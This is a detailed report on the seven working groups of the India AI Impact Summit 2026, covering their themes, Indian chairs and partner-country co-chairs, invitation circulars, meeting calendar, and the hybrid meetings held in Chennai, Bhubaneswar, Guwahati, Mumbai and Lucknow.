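# The working groups of the India AI Impact Summit: co-chairs, participating countries and timeline

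## How the summit came to have seven working groups

The India AI Impact Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence held in New Delhi in the week of 16 February 2026. It followed summits at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025, and was the first in the series hosted in the Global South (roughly, the poorer and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced it at the Paris summit, which India co-chaired. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) organised it through the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. Seven working groups, each led by India and one or more partner countries, did the preparatory work.

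According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, the summit series began with the existential risks of the most advanced AI systems, broadened at Seoul and Paris, and focused on the real-world impact of AI in New Delhi. The titles reflected this shift, changing from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Action Summit to the AI Impact Summit. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister at MeitY, told the lower house of parliament on 3 December 2025 that the New Delhi summit would produce recommendations for the long term, not immediate binding regulation (Press Information Bureau, *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 reflects India’s growing role in global AI discussions*, 2025).

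The New Delhi meeting can safely be called the first summit in the Global South only within the series that started at Bletchley Park. Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes it more broadly as the "first-ever global AI summit to be hosted in the Global South", but Indian official documents list the Global AI Summit on Africa, which Rwanda hosted, among its forerunners.

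### Three sutras and seven chakras

The organisers gave the programme two layers, both with Sanskrit names. The upper layer consists of three sutras, or guiding principles, which IndiaAI set out in an undated background note. Under "People", AI should serve humanity in all its diversity, respect cultural identity and dignity, and leave nobody behind. Under "Planet", AI should use fewer resources, and people should use it for climate resilience, environmental protection and scientific discovery. "Progress" is about sharing the benefits of AI by opening up access to data, computing power and models and applying AI in health care, education, governance and agriculture.

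Seven chakras come below the sutras. In the background note, a chakra is a theme, an area in which governments should cooperate, and the note does not mention working groups. By February 2026 the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, was using the two terms interchangeably, as in "Chakras or Working Groups". The names in the first column below follow IndiaAI's *About the Summit*, and the aims summarize that page and the background note.

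| Working group | Name in September 2025 | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | Human Capital | Spread AI skills fairly and help workers change jobs as AI alters employment. |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Inclusion | Encourage AI systems that accommodate the languages, cultures, disabilities and other needs of all their users. |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Safe & Trusted AI | Give every country the technical tools it needs to oversee AI, such as those for safety testing and auditing. |
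| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Resilience | Promote frugal, energy-saving AI that works where resources are scarce. |
| Science | Science | Promote AI in frontier research, with closer collaboration between countries and clear norms of transparency. |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Democratizing AI Resources | Make computing power, hardware and data affordable and available to all nations. |
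| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Social Good | Use AI to improve services in critical sectors and to raise productivity and growth. |

The wording of the background note allows a fairly clean match between chakras and sutras, although IndiaAI did not formally pair them. The note's paragraph on People covers human development, inclusive systems and safe deployment, the first three themes in the table. The paragraph on Planet covers resource efficiency and scientific discovery, the next two. The paragraph on Progress covers access to resources and the use of AI for social and economic development, the last two.

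Safety had been the whole subject at Bletchley Park, but it was now one of seven themes and was defined differently. The background note presents the problem as unequal access to oversight tools: auditing systems, automated detection of bias, privacy-enhancing technologies, and machine unlearning (methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model). Poorer countries often lack these tools, and IndiaAI preferred to supply them rather than rely only on regulation, which it thought might stifle innovation. The note's introduction names lost jobs, bias and rising energy use as dangers but does not mention catastrophic risk.

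A month before the summit, the AI Now Institute (2026), an American research institute, wrote that the framing "may be intentionally broad but can appear unfocused". It added that India had the hard task of organising a global summit in a fractious geopolitical environment. The breadth had a practical advantage for India in that environment, since a government with no interest in one theme could join another.

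### From four themes to seven

The summit's three themes, called sutras, came before its seven working groups, called chakras. In June 2025 India co-organised a session on AI and international cooperation at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations conference, held that year in Norway. The Indian official who opened the session named the summit's themes as people, planet and progress, and credited them to Modi. The Internet Governance Forum's live captions, *Open Forum #82 Catalyzing Equitable AI Impact* (2025), show no further list of topics in the official's opening remarks.

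MeitY was collecting opinions in India at the same time. IndiaAI held five virtual consultations that month with more than 300 stakeholders, according to *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Governance* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The stakeholders commented on the themes, the agenda and how outsiders could take part, with suggestions including technical submissions, research partnerships, mentoring networks and meetings with investors. The third consultation, on 7 June, was for start-ups, according to a contributor's comment on MyGov, the government's platform for public participation. MyGov also ran a written consultation open to anyone, *Public Consultation* (2025), from 6 to 30 June. It asked for views on the summit's themes, priorities and outcomes, and drew 645 submissions.

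At the beginning of August the plan still had four themes:

- democratisation of AI
- AI for social impact
- safe and trustworthy AI
- AI for the Global South

On 5 August, Crowell & Moring called these themes "proposed" and expected MeitY to announce others in the coming months. Each theme would have its own working group, side events, deliverables and demonstrations. The groups would bring together several countries and people from outside government to write recommendations and action plans, leading to a leaders' declaration. The G20, which India had chaired in 2023, works in much the same way. Its working groups meet through the year, and the leaders' declaration brings together what they have agreed.

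The seven themes were officially launched on 18 September 2025 at The Ashok in New Delhi, where the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology also unveiled the summit's logo and main initiatives. The date comes from the ministry's National e-Governance Division, and the place from the division's *AI Impact Summit 2026 (Pre Event), Delhi*. Digital India's *Government of India Unveils the Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives* (2025), the government's notice of the launch, lists the seven names. Attendees included Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology; Ajay Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

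The September launch is the earliest dated announcement of the seven themes, though perhaps not the first publication. The background note uses the same seven short names and seems to have been on the summit's website already. IndiaAI's *Call for Proposals*, an invitation to hold events before the summit, covers a period that starts on 11 August 2025 but lists the themes under their later, longer names. IndiaAI probably revised it after the launch, which still used the short names. On this evidence, the organisers went from four themes to seven between early August and mid-September, unless the law firm's information was out of date.

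Three of the four August themes carried over into the working groups. "Safe and trustworthy" became "Safe and Trusted", democratisation was narrowed to the resources needed to build AI, and social impact seems to have been split into Inclusion and Social Good. The Global South is no longer a separate theme, but it appears in the background note under safety, science and social good. Resilience was not among the four, but MeitY had already included using AI for "a resilient and sustainable planet" in a separate list of objectives. Only Human Capital and Science have no counterpart in either list.

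MeitY has said only in general terms that months of consultation shaped the summit's themes. It did so in a press release that NeGD posted on 2 January 2026 and that The Samikhsya carried in full as *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on ‘Democratizing AI’*. The ministry counted over 600 citizen responses through MyGov, stakeholder consultations with more than 500 organisations, and brainstorming sessions in cities including Oslo, Tokyo, New York and Paris. The first figure agrees with the 645 submissions on the platform. The second is well above the June figure of 300 stakeholders, perhaps because it includes later meetings or was counted differently, but the ministry did not explain.

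Nor did it trace any theme to a particular response, so the evidence that the consultation influenced the themes is circumstantial. The list changed after the consultation had closed, and some of its content matches what speakers said at the session in Norway. Togo's digital minister, Cina Lawson, named infrastructure, skills and datasets as the main obstacles to AI in Africa. Tomas Lamanauskas of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, repeated those points and added finance, trust and missing national policies. Human Capital and Democratizing AI Resources cover much of this. But the Indian official on the same panel said India had considered computing power, talent and data when it designed its own AI strategy, so the organisers may have heard mostly what they already believed.

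The names kept changing after the launch. "Inclusion" became "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" and "Resilience" became "Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency", with little change in substance. The change from "Social Good" to "AI for Economic Growth and Social Good" was more substantial. The background note had described that theme as the spread of AI applications in the public interest, and the later text added productivity, innovation and growth as aims in their own right.

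Official names for the chakras varied. The Press Information Bureau wrote "Economic Development" in some places where IndiaAI wrote "Economic Growth". Prasada's statement of 3 December introduced seven chakras but left out Science, and its list reaches seven only if "Resilience" and "Innovation and Efficiency" count as separate items. The number was still seven in the declaration of 19 February 2026, published by the Ministry of External Affairs (2026), which calls for cooperation along "the seven Chakras (pillars)" but reduces the resilience theme to the energy efficiency of AI systems.

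### Working group meetings and pre-summit events

Two kinds of meeting took place in the months before the summit, and press reports do not always distinguish between them. The working group meetings were part of the official preparation. MeitY ran them, and delegates from the participating governments attended to work on their group's theme. Other organisations ran the pre-summit events, and IndiaAI let them use the summit's name and logo.

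IndiaAI's call was open to government agencies, universities, international organisations, companies, charities, think tanks and industry associations. They could propose anything from a panel discussion to a hackathon, but the event had to relate to the summit's themes, take place between 11 August 2025 and 31 January 2026, and not be purely online. IndiaAI reviewed applications as they came in and could withdraw its recognition at any time. Hosts paid their own costs, though in exceptional cases they could ask for up to 200,000 rupees for an event in India or 500,000 rupees for one abroad. IndiaAI would pay this support only after the event and against receipts. Hosts had to submit a summary report within seven days of the event.

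The call states more than once that recognising an event did not mean IndiaAI or the government endorsed its content, speakers or conclusions. It also says the events were supposed to produce recommendations that would inform the summit's deliberations. By the time of the January release, organisations had held about 300 events, including 57 in more than 25 countries outside India. With so many reports, it is hard to judge how much influence any one of them had.

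One well-documented case is a closed-door dialogue in New Delhi titled "Science, Safety and Society". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, organised it with two Indian think tanks, Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation, and MeitY designated it an official pre-summit event. Although officials attended, it was a meeting of invited experts, not a working group session. The participants included Abhishek Singh, the chief executive of IndiaAI, Sood, Russell, and representatives of Microsoft India, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The three panels covered international governance and safety, inclusion and social good, and the future of work, which together touched four of the seven themes. Speakers on the governance panel asked for attention to problems that international discussions tend to overlook, such as caste-based bias.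 The Oxford group expected the dialogue's findings to feed into the summit's outputs.

Other cases are less clear, because the IndiaAI Mission sometimes acted as co-organiser. On 11 December 2025 the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai, held a conclave on safe and trusted AI with the Mission. Digital India's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* announced it as a "Pre-Summit Event", although one of the working groups covered the same subject and the Mission was in charge of all seven. The label alone therefore does not establish whether a working group met on a given day.

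## What the planning documents say about co-chairs, invitations and dates

Each working group had an Indian chair, and in at least six of the seven India shared the lead with one or two partner governments. Official summaries often leave out the chairs and co-chairs, as does, for instance, the Press Information Bureau's explainer of 8 February 2026, which describes all seven groups. The table below combines IndiaAI's pages on individual groups with press releases, an embassy's invitation, news reports and interviews with two of the chairs. Its last column gives the city of each group's hybrid (in-person and online) meeting.

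### Chairs and country co-chairs

| Working group | Indian chair | Post | Country co-chairs | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | T. G. Sitharam | Former chairman, All India Council for Technical Education | Not identified | Guwahati |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Rajesh Aggarwal | Chief Secretary, Government of Maharashtra | Switzerland, Nigeria | Hyderabad |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Balaraman Ravindran | Professor and head of the school of data science and AI, IIT Madras | Brazil, Japan | Chennai |
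| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Pankaj Agarwal | Secretary, Ministry of Power | France | Bengaluru (tentative) |
| Science | Abhay Karandikar | Secretary, Department of Science and Technology | Canada, Singapore | Mumbai |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Saurabh Garg | Secretary, Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation | Egypt, Kenya | Not identified |
| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Debjani Ghosh | Distinguished Fellow, NITI Aayog (the government's policy think tank) | Netherlands, Indonesia | Lucknow |

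Three rows rely only on the organisers' website. IndiaAI's *Science Working Group*, *Resilience, Innovation, & Efficiency Working Group* and *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group* each list the Indian chair and partner countries in a leadership section. Other reports are consistent with these pages. Elets eGov's *IndiaAI convenes hybrid working group meeting on AI for economic growth* (2026) describes a co-chairs' session in Lucknow at which Ghosh spoke alongside Harry Verweij, an ambassador-at-large from the Dutch foreign ministry. Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for AI and digital affairs, mentioned the French co-chairmanship of the resilience group in remarks reported by South Asian Herald (2026). Anne Bouverot, the French special envoy for AI, called it a joint French and Indian group in a keynote summarised in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale*.

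The Summit Secretariat, the government office that issued the invitations, identified Switzerland and Nigeria as co-chairs of the Inclusion group in a letter reproduced in *Cumbre sobre el impacto de la IA en la India 2026* (Embassy of India, Lima, 2025). AI Spectrum India's report on the group's meeting in Hyderabad, *India pushes inclusive AI ahead of Impact Summit 2026*, identifies Aggarwal as the Indian chair. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador and a director at the Federal Office for Communications, spoke at that meeting.

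A Press Information Bureau release (2025) gives Ravindran's role in the Safe and Trusted AI group. In a later interview, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, Singh and Ravindran (2026) discussed the group's work with its partner countries, Brazil and Japan, and Ravindran praised both co-chairs. Another interview in the same series, *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026), gives Garg's role. An official statement quoted in Eastern Mirror's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on democratisation of AI* lists India, Egypt and Kenya as co-chairs of his group.

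For Human Capital, the remaining working group, Press Information Bureau's *Guwahati to Host Human Capital Working Group Meeting* (2026) confirms Sitharam as chair, but the partner countries have not been identified.

Official descriptions differ on whether India and its partners were equals. IndiaAI's group pages list an "India Co-Chair" and one or more "Country Co-Chairs", which suggests they were. The Secretariat's letter on Inclusion describes India as leading the group, with the other two countries "serving as Co-Chairs". Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* also describes India as chairing every group alongside international co-chairs. Ravindran's own title varies, from "Chair" in the government's release for the Chennai meeting to "a co-chair" in a speech reported by IIT Madras. The titles do not show how the leaders divided the work.

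IndiaAI's pages name the Indian chair and include a biography, but identify the partner only by country. Other sources name some of the partner countries' representatives, such as Verweij for the Netherlands. Ravindran referred to Brazil's representative as Ambassador Garcia but did not name the Japanese co-chair.

None of the seven Indian chairs came from MeitY, although the ministry ran the whole process. Garg, Karandikar and Agarwal each held the rank of Secretary, the top civil service post in an Indian ministry or department. Their departments often had an obvious connection with the subject. The head of the power ministry, for example, chaired the group on AI's use of energy. Ghosh had the strongest industry background, having been president of Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, and head of Intel in South Asia. Ravindran had chaired the committee that drafted India's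 AI governance guidelines.

The table lists Aggarwal's later post. In May 2025 he was Secretary of the Department of Empowerment of Persons with Disabilities, according to a notice from the department (DEPwD, 2025). By the time of the Hyderabad meeting he was Chief Secretary of Maharashtra, the state's most senior civil servant. A group on inclusion fits the disability post better, so he may have taken the chair before he moved and kept it afterwards. His biography in Zero Project's *#ZeroConIndia Speakers* also lists a computer science degree from IIT Delhi in the 1980s, with AI among his main interests, and says he was Maharashtra's IT secretary from 2011 to 2015.

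### How India paired the countries

The six groups whose partners are known had eleven country co-chairs, and none of these countries co-chaired more than one group. Three groups paired a rich country with a developing one: Japan with Brazil, Switzerland with Nigeria, and the Netherlands with Indonesia. The other three fit this pattern less well. One paired two African countries, Egypt and Kenya. Another paired two wealthy countries, Canada and Singapore, although Singapore also belongs to the G77, the UN bloc of developing countries. France was India's only partner in the resilience group.

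India counts as part of the Global South, so every group had at least one leader from there. The eleven countries do not include the United States or China, and France is the only one of the three countries that hosted earlier summits in the series to appear among them. The missing Human Capital partners could include the United States, China or another earlier host.

IndiaAI's group pages and the Inclusion letter give no reason for the choice of countries and don't make clear whether India approached these governments or they volunteered. Nidhi Singh, the Carnegie India researcher who interviewed Ravindran, called Brazil and Japan an interesting combination, describing Brazil as one of the Global South's most active voices on technology governance and Japan as one of the most advanced AI economies. Ravindran replied that he had been surprised by how similarly the two countries saw AI and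 its regulation, but did not explain how they became his co-chairs.

France and India at least already had a working relationship. India had co-chaired the Paris summit, and on 7 November 2025 Bouverot and Amit Shukla of India's foreign ministry co-chaired a roundtable on AI policy in Bengaluru, the city where the resilience group planned to meet. The roundtable was part of a continuing series of Franco-Indian dialogues. IndiaAI lists it as a related pre-summit event but does not connect it with the choice of France.

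### The circular for the Democratizing AI Resources group

The invitations went out through diplomatic channels. India's embassy in Budapest published the full text of one on its website, the Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting* of the Democratizing AI Resources group. In it, the Secretariat invited government representatives and international organisations to a 90-minute online meeting on 6 November 2025. The meeting was set for 5:30 pm in India, which was 2 pm in Egypt, 3 pm in Kenya, 9 pm in Tokyo and 7 am in Washington.

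The provisional agenda was as follows.

| Time in India | Item | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 5:30 pm | Welcome remarks | 10 minutes |
| 5:40 pm | Introduction to the summit | 10 minutes |
| 5:50 pm | Presentation on the working group, its priorities and its deliverables | 10 minutes |
| 6:00 pm | Open discussion | 55 minutes |
| 6:55 pm | Concluding remarks | 5 minutes |

The online meeting was open to every invited government and set aside 55 minutes, more than half its time, for discussion. If twenty delegations had wanted to speak, each would have had less than three minutes. The Secretariat also asked for written comments on the Issue Note, and any presentations, by 13 November, a week after the meeting.

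Delegates had to register by 5 November on a form that would automatically send them the link to the call. The organisers planned to open the call an hour early so that people could test their sound and video. The Secretariat promised to let only a few of its staff see delegates' personal data and to destroy the data after the summit, so the registration records, which would show who signed up, may no longer exist.

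The Issue Note, a short paper annexed to the circular, sets out the Secretariat's case for the group. It defines the basic resources of AI as computing power, datasets, foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can build on) and skilled people. The Secretariat argues that these resources are concentrated in a few places, so many countries, particularly in the Global South, risk being left behind.

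According to the note, wider access would also benefit richer countries and companies. More countries could develop AI, supply chains would be more resilient, and the world would depend less on a few suppliers. Computing centres shared between countries could open new markets and reduce the concentration of carbon emissions around existing clusters. Wider access to models and training data could make AI systems more representative of the world's population and less biased.

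The model for this was digital public infrastructure, meaning shared digital systems, such as those for identity and payments, on which governments and companies can build services. India has promoted the idea abroad for years. The Secretariat suggested that similar principles could apply to AI and that its basic resources could become "shared global Public Goods". The note does not specify who would pay for them or who would decide how to allocate scarce computing power.

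It ends with three guiding questions, here in shortened form:

1. How can international cooperation make AI resources more available and affordable, particularly for the Global South?
2. What practical ways are there to pool and share AI infrastructure?
3. What can development institutions, technology providers and advanced economies do to support access to foundation models and infrastructure?

The questions to governments are about how to reach the goal, not whether to pursue it. They are also narrower than the note's opening. The first question covers datasets and skilled people only as part of "foundational AI resources", while the second and third are mainly about infrastructure and models. Skills may receive less attention here because they had their own working group, Human Capital.

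The circular does not mention Garg, Egypt or Kenya. It announces a presentation on deliverables, but the note does not describe any. A ministry preparing for the meeting could therefore have formed a view on the general theme but not on specific proposals.

### The invitation to the Inclusion group

The Secretariat's calendar listed the Inclusion group's first meeting for 17 November, also online and 90 minutes long. The invitation that the Embassy of India, Lima published is a covering letter with the circular and Issue Note attached. K. Mohammed Y. Safirulla signed the letter for the Secretariat. He was also a director of the IndiaAI Mission, according to IIT Madras.

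The letter gives more detail than the resources circular about how invitations were distributed. In it, Safirulla asked diplomatic missions to pass the material to whichever ministries and authorities they thought appropriate. The missions and the governments receiving the letter therefore helped choose the participants, and a country's delegate could have come from a digital ministry, a social affairs ministry or somewhere else.

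The time to find the right official and register could be short. The embassy in Lima posted the letter online on Saturday 15 November, and the meeting began on Monday at 5 pm in India (6:30 am in Peru). The embassy may well have contacted Peruvian ministries earlier by other means, but anyone who relied on the website had only a weekend.

The letter invites only "government representatives", whereas the resources circular also invites international organisations. This may only be a difference in wording, since Ravindran recalled that his own group included both. Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Chennai*, an entry in an official events calendar, adds "experts". The plan in August was for people from outside government to take part in the groups, but neither November invitation extends to companies or charities. IndiaAI's group pages do have a form for public suggestions,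 with a limit that appears to be 2,000 characters.

These documents are good evidence of what the Secretariat intended and which formal roles it assigned. They do not prove that a particular government received an invitation, sent someone or spoke. Their authorship is also uncertain. The resources circular carries the Secretariat's name, but its Issue Note has no named author, so Egypt and Kenya may have helped write the note or may have first seen it when everyone else did.

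### The planned calendar

Indian embassies circulated an overview of the working groups to foreign governments. Under the plan it described, the first meetings would begin in the week of 3 November 2025. Each group would hold at least three virtual meetings and one hybrid meeting, and finish by the end of December. The seven groups would therefore hold at least 28 meetings in a little over eight weeks.

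On paper, the start went to plan. The resources group's meeting was in the first week, and the Inclusion group's first meeting was eleven days later, on 17 November. That left the Inclusion group only about six weeks for two more virtual meetings, a hybrid meeting and, if it followed the same procedure as the resources group, a round of written comments.

The organisers then scheduled several of the hybrid meetings after the deadline:

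| Working group | City | Date in official announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and Trusted AI | Chennai | 11 December 2025 |
| Human Capital | Guwahati | 5–6 January 2026 |
| Science | Mumbai | 8 January 2026 |
| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Lucknow | 12 January 2026 |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Bengaluru | 16–20 January 2026 (tentative) |

Only the Chennai date in this list falls within the original period. The delay mattered because governments needed time after the last discussions to approve any text before the summit. The safety group would have had more than nine weeks after its hybrid meeting, and the resilience group about four, or slightly less if it met at the end of its tentative period.

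The dates given for the summit itself also varied. The November invitations gave 19 and 20 February, the December release for Chennai gave 15 to 20 February, and the February explainer gave 16 to 20 February.

Some of the hybrid meetings were meant for a wider audience than the online ones. The Press Information Bureau announced that the Guwahati meeting would bring together policymakers, academics, industry experts and practitioners. The Mumbai meeting was also called the "Conclave on AI for Science". IndiaAI organised it with the state government of Maharashtra and two AI initiatives, one of them BharatGen at IIT Bombay, and invited the public to register for part of it.

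The December conclave at IIT Madras was only part of the Chennai programme. According to the Press Information Bureau, an inauguration on the evening of 10 December would be followed on 11 December by a full-day pre-summit event and a closed-door hybrid meeting of the working group. Digital India instead lists a working group meeting in Chennai on 10 January 2026, which could be a second meeting or an error in the month.

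## What the records of the meetings show

All seven working groups met in India between 11 December 2025 and 20 January 2026. The meetings usually consisted of a public conference, with speeches and panels, and a closed session for the group itself. Most accounts come from the organisers or hosts, who described the public part at length and the closed part in a sentence or not at all.

| Working group | City and date | Local host | State officials from | Foreign co-chairs among the speakers | Closed session |
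|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and Trusted AI | Chennai, 11 December | IIT Madras | Tamil Nadu | Japan (on the programme) | Yes |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Bhubaneswar, 18 December | Government of Odisha | Odisha | Egypt | Not mentioned |
| Human Capital | Guwahati, 5–6 January | IIT Guwahati, Government of Assam | Assam | None named | Not mentioned |
| Science | Mumbai, 8 January | IIT Bombay, Government of Maharashtra | Maharashtra | None named | Yes |
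| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Lucknow, 12 January | Government of Uttar Pradesh | Uttar Pradesh | Netherlands, Indonesia | Yes |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Hyderabad, 16 January | IIT Hyderabad | Telangana | Switzerland | Yes |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Bengaluru, 20 January | Indian Institute of Science | Karnataka | None named | Not mentioned |

"Not mentioned" does not mean that there was no closed session, only that the hosts and reporters did not describe one.

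### Chennai in detail

The Chennai meeting has the fullest record because the host published both a programme and a press release. The programme, IIT Madras' *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), lists two parallel tracks on 11 December, one in an auditorium open to the public and the other in a smaller hall in the same building.

| Time | Auditorium (public) | Hall 1 (closed) |
|---|---|---|
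| 9:30–10:10 am | Opening remarks by Ravindran, Amit Shukla of the foreign ministry and MeitY officials | |
| 10:10–10:30 am | Keynote on the AI Safety Commons by Peter Mattson, online | |
| 10:50 am–12:15 pm | Panel on the AI Safety Commons | Roundtable on AI governance guidelines |
| 1:15–1:35 pm | Keynote by Yoichi Iida, Japan's co-chair | |
| 1:35–3:00 pm | Panel on governance guidelines | Roundtable on the AI Safety Commons |

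The two roundtables were each due to last 85 minutes, with about 20 people in the room and others online, so the group had just under three hours planned for closed discussion. Anyone who attended both roundtables missed both panels. Speakers on the morning panel could raise their points about the AI Safety Commons again in the afternoon roundtable, but the public panel on governance came after the closed discussion of that subject.

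The AI Safety Commons was a proposed shared collection of resources for making AI safer, with a focus on the Global South. It might include datasets, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), software tools, examples of good practice and governance protocols. Mattson, who introduced it, is the founder and president of MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The organisers were still asking whether countries needed or wanted such a collection. The governance sessions dealt with the gap between policy and practice, particularly how governments in the Global South could turn general principles into rules and procedures that work locally.

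For the panel on the Commons, IIT Madras listed these speakers:

- Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers
- Ashish Tewari of Infosys, an Indian IT company
- Patrick Keane of the UK's AI Security Institute
- Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research, online
- Mitesh Khapra of IIT Madras and Richa Singh of IIT Jodhpur

Niyati Chhaya of the company Hyperbots was to moderate. The governance panel had two speakers from Indian research and advocacy organisations, Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi and Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab. The other three came from companies: Hector de Rivoire of Microsoft, Nitarshan Rajkumar of Anthropic and Ivana Bartoletti of Wipro. Rajkumar and Bartoletti took part online. Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan, an IndiaAI official, moderated.

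This list shows who was invited to speak, not who came. The programme gives the panellists for both panels as "TBD" (to be determined). The press release, IIT Madras (2025), confirms that both panels took place but does not name the panellists. It also confirms Mattson's online keynote but does not mention Iida, who may have spoken without being reported or may not have spoken. The programme does identify Iida as the Japanese co-chair, whom Ravindran did not name in the later interview. It has no slot for the Brazilian co-chair.

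The press release is better evidence for the speakers it quotes. T. R. B. Rajaa, Tamil Nadu's industries minister, opened the conclave on the evening of 10 December and said the state already had a policy on ethical AI but wanted to improve it. Sriraam Natarajan of the University of Texas at Dallas gave a scientific keynote. Safirulla, the Secretariat official who signed the Inclusion group's invitation, said the Chennai discussions would contribute to the leaders' declaration.

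Digital India had called the public conclave a pre-summit event, but IIT Madras presented it as an official working group event and named the group as co-organiser, which is why some reports describe the whole day as a working group meeting. Only the roundtables in Hall 1 were closed discussions of the kind described in the planning documents.

Digital India's calendar entry for a working group meeting in Chennai on 10 January 2026 is probably a mistake. The conclave opened on 10 December, so someone may have typed the wrong month. The January date was also a Saturday, while all the other meetings were on weekdays. There is no known programme, release or news report of a January meeting in Chennai.

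The main reason for doubt is that the calendar is otherwise reliable. Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Guwahati* and *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Hyderabad* have the right dates, although the Guwahati entry leaves out the second day. Safirulla also spoke in December of further consultations across India. The safety group could therefore have held a small follow-up, but nobody has described one.

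### The Democratizing AI Resources group in Bhubaneswar

The Democratizing AI Resources group met on 18 December, a week after the Chennai meeting, in Bhubaneswar, the capital of the eastern state of Odisha. The IndiaAI Mission hosted the meeting with the state government, and Egypt co-chaired it, according to Lokmat Times' *Odisha govt and India AI Mission host key meet* (2025), a story from the news agency IANS. The participants discussed data infrastructure, access to computing power, skills and uses of AI in particular sectors.

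A local news report, Tathya's *Odisha Hosts IndiaAI Resource Conclave* (2025), gives more names. Ahmed Hefnawy, an AI governance expert, spoke for Egypt and promised to represent the interests of the Global South. Sudeep Shrivastava spoke for MeitY and Shreepad Karmalkar for IIT Bhubaneswar. The state sent its IT minister, Mukesh Mahaling, and its chief secretary, Manoj Ahuja, who talked about using AI in government administration. Tathya also lists the secretary of the statistics ministry, Garg's post, among the dignitaries, but without a name. Neither report mentions Kenya, the group's other co-chair, or names a company, although both say people from industry attended.

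Vishal Kumar Dev, the state's top IT official, expected a roadmap from Bhubaneswar to go to the New Delhi summit, where more than 50 countries would finalise a "global charter" on access to AI resources. That aim was much more specific than anything in the group's Issue Note. But the reports do not describe the roadmap, and it is hard to tell how much of the day was international work. The meeting opened a three-day state conference on AI, and Mahaling described its main purpose as aligning Odisha with the national programme.

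### Five meetings in January

The Human Capital group met at IIT Guwahati on 5 and 6 January. MeitY, the IndiaAI Mission, the institute and the Assam government hosted the meeting. The official account, the Press Information Bureau's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), IndiaAI, Government of Assam* (2026), came out on the first evening and covers only that day.

Two Assam officials gave the most pessimistic speeches. Syedain Abbasi warned that a few global companies or countries could come to control AI, and that AI threatened the outsourcing jobs that India's IT industry had grown on. K. S. Gopinath Narayan wanted governments to favour AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them. Gautam Barua, a former director of the institute, argued that instead of training individual experts, universities could give many more people specialised AI tools that raise their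 competence. He also called for social protection for workers who lose out.

The first of two panels discussed women's jobs, including the automation of entry-level work, wage gaps and unequal access to AI training. Its speakers included Urmi Tat of Salesforce, Sanjay Kukreja of the Indian outsourcing company eClerx and Tanu Goyal of ICRIER, an economic think tank in New Delhi. The second panel, on education, had speakers from the American IT company Kyndryl and from two Indian education organisations, ConveGenius and Rocket Learning. Staff of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, moderated both.

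The release names no speaker from a foreign government, so it does not help identify the group's missing country co-chairs. The group was to draw up its main recommendations on the second day, and the organisers said these would inform "national policy outcomes". That is an odd aim for a group meant to bring countries together, although an IndiaAI official also told the meeting that its results would inform global discussions at the summit.

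Speakers again mixed national and international aims when the Science group met at IIT Bombay's research park in Mumbai on 8 January. Shukla, from the foreign ministry, said AI in science should be a public good. Aggarwal, who chaired the Inclusion group but spoke here as Maharashtra's chief secretary, said the summit "strengthens our sovereignty" and gives India a competitive edge. Kavita Bhatia, IndiaAI's chief operating officer, said the group's recommendations could strengthen India's research ecosystem. The Press Information Bureau reported these remarks in *Conclave on AI for Science Sets the Agenda* (2026).

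The foreign speakers named in the release were academics at American universities. Amit Sheth of the University of South Carolina presented neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit knowledge and rules, and described its uses in health, pharmaceuticals and manufacturing. Pramod Khargonekar of the University of California, Irvine, spoke about engineers working alongside machines. Amit Apte of IISER Pune, an Indian research institute, was more cautious about AI in fundamental science and asked for mathematical rigour. One panel discussed how international collaboration could serve local needs, and another discussed how to evaluate public spending on AI. The working group then met in private. The release does not name any company or mention the country co-chairs, Canada and Singapore.

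The Lucknow meeting on 12 January is much better evidence of international participation. It ran alongside the first day of a larger AI conference in Uttar Pradesh, one of eight regional conferences the government was organising across India, as Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI, MeitY & Government of Uttar Pradesh Set to Host Regional AI* (2026) had announced the day before. The day's main announcements, a state AI programme of about 20 billion rupees and 62 AI and data laboratories, came from the conference, which focused on health care. Press Information Bureau's *Lucknow Hosts Uttar Pradesh Regional AI Impact Conference* (2026) covers both events, but nothing in it suggests that the working group had a part in those decisions.

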